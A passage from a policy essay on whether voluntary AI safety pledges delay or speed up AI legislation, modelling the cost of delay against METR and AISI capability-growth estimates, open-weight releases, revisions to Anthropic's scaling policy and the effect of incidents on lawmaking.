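**Crowding in.** Wildeford makes the general argument that company policies become joint commitments, then common practice, then law. He wrote this at the Paris summit in February 2025, where companies were publishing the frameworks they had promised in Seoul. California made such frameworks mandatory seven months later. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, told AP that state laws were now adding to the pressure on Congress. State laws may therefore be a step between company pledges and federal law.

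Pledges could also become enforceable without a new statute. Courts decide whether a company was negligent partly by looking at what others in its industry do, so Wildeford argues that a practice that spreads through pledges can become a standard companies are liable for ignoring. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices, and that a White House task force is considering how liability laws apply to them. A company that publicly promises an audit and skips it could be easier to pursue than one that promised nothing. But no court appears yet to have held an AI developer liable for falling short of a safety pledge.

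The evidence for crowding in is strongest at the state level, while the evidence for vacuum-filling is strongest at the federal level. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because California's legislature was willing to pass a safety bill twice, so companies' promises could influence the contents of the second bill. Congress had no majority ready to use the promises in the same way.

It will be hard to judge the accord's effect on the new Congress from votes alone. Democrats will be four short of the 60 senators usually needed to end debate on a bill, and to override a veto they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. A bill could easily fail for those reasons. If a Republican who had backed mandatory audits in 2026 withdrew that support in 2027 because the companies had hired auditors, that would be much better evidence of displacement. If that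 Republican instead proposed to make those audits compulsory, the accord would have helped to produce a law.

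## How fast-changing AI alters the cost of delay

If the 2026 accord puts off a federal AI law by a year, the harm depends on what happens during that year. In climate policy, the harm from delay grows fairly steadily, because warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. AI capability has been growing exponentially, so a year's delay could do far more harm later than it does now.

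### What a year's delay adds to warming

Suppose every country keeps its emissions flat for one more year and makes its planned cuts a year late. The world emits one extra year's worth of carbon dioxide, which at today's rate contains about 12 billion tonnes of carbon. McLaren used a middle value of 1.65 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, so the delay adds about 0.02 °C. Ten years of delay would add about 0.2 °C.

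Carbon removal could later take out the extra carbon and undo roughly that much warming. It wouldn't bring back species lost in the meantime, and it might never reach the necessary scale. But researchers can at least estimate how much removal a given delay would require.

### How fast AI has improved

AI has no equivalent of the tonne of carbon. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models on tasks, mostly in software, and compares them with skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model should complete half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) put this at about 4 minutes for the original GPT-4 from 2023 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from late 2025.

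The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a similar estimate for hacking tasks, at 80% reliability. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives two estimates made three months apart.

| Measure | Basis of estimate | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR, software tasks | Models since 2019 | 196 days |
| METR, software tasks | Models since 2023 | 131 days |
| METR, software tasks | Models since 2024 | 89 days |
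| AISI, cyber tasks | Estimate of November 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI, cyber tasks | Estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months |

Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both AISI trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend, and that its fitted curve was not a prediction.

These tests have few tasks hard enough for the newest models. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. When METR added Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and it limited how much text the models could process because otherwise they succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon.

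The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In March, METR (2026) thought that correcting errors in the human task times might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted in November, found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort the trend itself, but this possibility remained untested.

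METR also spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic looking at unreleased models and internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these findings properly.

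Other evidence suggests slower progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI and Google employees work with AI to argue that models handle far shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. At OpenAI, the 80% horizon on such work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on the chart implied. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), included more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Both sides are probably describing the same pattern, in which AI has improved very quickly at work that a computer can check and less quickly at work that needs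 judgment.

### Longer tasks and greater risk

A doubling in task length doesn't mean that risk doubles. It doesn't even double the degree of automation, as one of the main researchers behind the time horizon work explained in another METR post from January (METR, 2026). A model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to fix.

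Each doubling of the time horizon may not be an equal step in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

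Risk can also jump at a threshold. Suppose a dangerous attack would take an expert 40 hours. Doubling a model's horizon from 1 hour to 2 leaves it far short of that, but doubling it from 20 hours to 40 lets the model carry out the attack about half the time. Whether the model then causes harm depends on who can use it and how well the target defends itself.

For example, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An older OpenAI model had failed every time. A typical successful run by the newer of the two models cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave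 the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that the newest models could "perhaps likely" break into some share of British company networks on their own, but that the test didn't show that they could reliably break into any well-protected one.

So there is no measured doubling time for the risk from AI. The calculation below has to assume one.

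### The pledge example with rising stakes

In the earlier pledge example, lawmakers weighed the political cost, *K*, against the stakes, *s*, multiplied by the missing control. The missing control was 10 units without the pledge and 6 with it. Now suppose the stakes double every *T* months and nothing else changes.

Without the pledge, lawmakers pass the law once *s* exceeds *K*/10. With the pledge, they wait until *s* exceeds *K*/6, which is 1.67 times as high. The stakes take *T* × log₂(10/6) months to rise from the first threshold to the second, so the pledge delays the law by about 0.74*T*. If the stakes double every 12 months, the delay is 8.8 months. If they double every 4 months, it is 2.9 months.

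Faster change therefore shortens the delay that a pledge can cause, because the stakes soon outweigh the reassurance it gives. The stakes at passage are 1.67 times higher whether change is fast or slow. If each month's harm equals the stakes times the missing control, total harm during the delay is a third as large in the faster case. This counts against the view that rapid progress automatically makes pledges more dangerous.

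But passing a law and bringing it into force both take time. Suppose lawmakers start work when the condition for passing the law is met, and the law applies 24 months later.

| | Stakes double every 12 months | Stakes double every 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay caused by the pledge | 8.8 months | 2.9 months |
| Rise in stakes during that delay | 1.67 times | 1.67 times |
| Rise in stakes over the next 24 months | 4 times | 64 times |
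| Total rise in stakes | 6.7 times | 107 times |

In the faster case, the lead time matters far more than the pledge. Halving the lead time to 12 months would cut the rise over that period from 64-fold to 8-fold, while removing the pledge would avoid a 1.67-fold rise.

For the law to apply on the day the stakes reach *K*/10, lawmakers who understood this would have to start 24 months earlier, when the stakes were a quarter of that level in the slower case and one sixty-fourth in the faster case. Few legislatures will fight over a danger that still looks one sixty-fourth as large as the one they would normally act on. A pledge may be most persuasive then, because it seems a proportionate response to a small problem.

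The short delays also depend on *K* staying constant. AI companies that grow quickly may gain political influence just as quickly. If *K* doubles as fast as the stakes do, the stakes never catch up, and a pledge that blocks the law today will continue to do so indefinitely.

### How long two AI laws took

A lead time of 24 months is realistic, although it depends on when you start counting. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 51 months before the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. But the proposal came before ChatGPT and didn't contain those duties. The European Parliament voted for detailed rules on foundation models in June 2023, about 26 months before the duties began to apply.

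California was quicker. Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The process took 23 months if counted from February 2024, when he introduced SB 1047, which was later vetoed.

| Law and starting point | Months until in force | Rise in stakes if they double every 12 months | If every 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Commission's proposal | 51 | 19 times | 6,900 times |
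| AI Act, Parliament's vote on foundation models | 26 | 4.5 times | 91 times |
| SB 53, counting from SB 1047 | 23 | 3.8 times | 54 times |
| SB 53, its own introduction | 12 | 2 times | 8 times |

The 6,900 figure mainly illustrates the risk of assuming that stakes keep doubling every four months for years. It is not an estimate of anything that happened.

SB 53 moved quickly partly because legislators had already argued over a stricter bill and companies were already publishing safety frameworks. If a pledge shortens the lead time in this way, it could save more time than it loses. In the faster case, cutting the lead time by 3 months makes up for the 2.9 months by which the pledge delays the start.

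### Steps that a later law can't undo

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and no regulator can recall the copies. People can also remove many of the safeguards. Someone who steals the weights of an unreleased model can spread them in the same way.

Haigh expects open models with cyber abilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's during 2027. He bases this on AISI reporting that open models now trail the best closed ones by four to six months, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If a legislature started work on the day a dangerous ability appeared in a closed model, and its law took effect 24 months later, the ability would, at the current gap, already have been free to download for 18 to 20 months. The law could still punish misuse or pay for better defences, but it would be too late to control access.

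Delay can also make the law less attractive. Suppose an open release permanently removes 5 of the 10 units of control that the law in the pledge example would have provided. At *s* = 1 and *K* = 7, lawmakers would have passed the original law, but they won't accept a political cost of 7 for the remaining 5 units. A pledge that delays the law until the release therefore blocks it permanently, even if the companies drop the pledge the next day.

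Climate change also causes irreversible losses, so the contrast is not absolute. But most of the case for cutting emissions remains after extra carbon is released, because each additional tonne still adds to warming.

This is a fairly strong argument for dealing early with the release and theft of weights, but a weaker one for regulating everything early. Most open models aren't dangerous, many researchers depend on them, and a rule about how companies report incidents would work almost as well if it came a year late.

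### Pledges that change and laws that don't

A company can revise its own safety policy at any time. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles increasingly dangerous models, Anthropic committed to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

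One argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, as can happen in the race model of Han and colleagues. But a commitment that lapses when the race is close offers the least protection when people are most likely to need it. A lawmaker who had valued the old pledge at 4 units would have had to notice the revision and lower the estimate, and someone would have had to revive any bill set aside in the meantime.

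Laws have the opposite weakness, which is that they can go out of date. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. If that threshold was right when negotiators chose it, and the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years. Tests go out of date even faster. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure a test called Zero Energy, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. A law that named a particular test as proof of safety could be useless before it took effect.

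Flexible voluntary rules avoid some of this delay. A company can tie its precautions to what a model can do, so that they tighten as soon as the model improves, without waiting for a vote. But somebody has to decide when the model has reached the threshold. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes one such threshold at Anthropic, the point at which its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

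In August 2026 Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times for October on Anthropic's own index of test results. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would give about 1.7 times, just short of the threshold, but the uncertainty is wide enough that the true figure could be on either side. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the threshold had probably been crossed. Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting METR in, but it still set the threshold, chose what evidence the public could see, and will decide what follows.

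Laws can include some of this flexibility. The AI Act lets the Commission change the computing threshold without passing a new Act, and SB 53 lets each company write its own framework. The drawback of SB 53's approach is that it allows the kind of revision Anthropic made. Enforceable rules also aren't always more durable than pledges. President Trump, for example, revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

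### When an incident speeds up a law

So far the stakes have risen smoothly, but lawmakers tend to learn about them in jumps. In the pledge example at *K* = 7, the control still missing after the pledge is worth only 6, so the law doesn't pass. If an accident persuades lawmakers that the stakes are 20% higher, that value rises to 7.2 and the law passes. The accident might also lower their opinion of the pledge, especially if a company that signed it was responsible.

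Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, that binding international rules on AI may become possible only after a crisis. They cite the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017, which led to stronger national cyber authorities. A crisis shortens the time for decisions and makes them harder for opponents to block. The opportunity passes as attention moves on, and the quality of the new rules depends on what people prepared beforehand.

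New rules can follow a crisis at very different speeds. Governments adopted a treaty on notifying each other of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl explosion, but a binding convention on the safety of nuclear plants took effect only in 1996. The list also leaves out most crises that changed little. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that not every crisis leads to new rules, but they don't estimate how many do.

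OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is an early test for AI, and by early December it had led to bills but no federal law. The pressure has continued. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, and says the UK's prime minister hopes for a global agreement on AI.

Companies' pledges could help in such a moment, because legislators in a hurry can turn existing practices into law, as US officials did with the food safety method HACCP after the contaminated hamburgers of 1993. But a new pledge could also delay legislation until public attention has faded. The White House accord came about ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. If public attention lasts three or four months after an incident, even the 2.9-month delay in the faster case would use most of that time, and lawmakers might then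 have to wait for the next incident.
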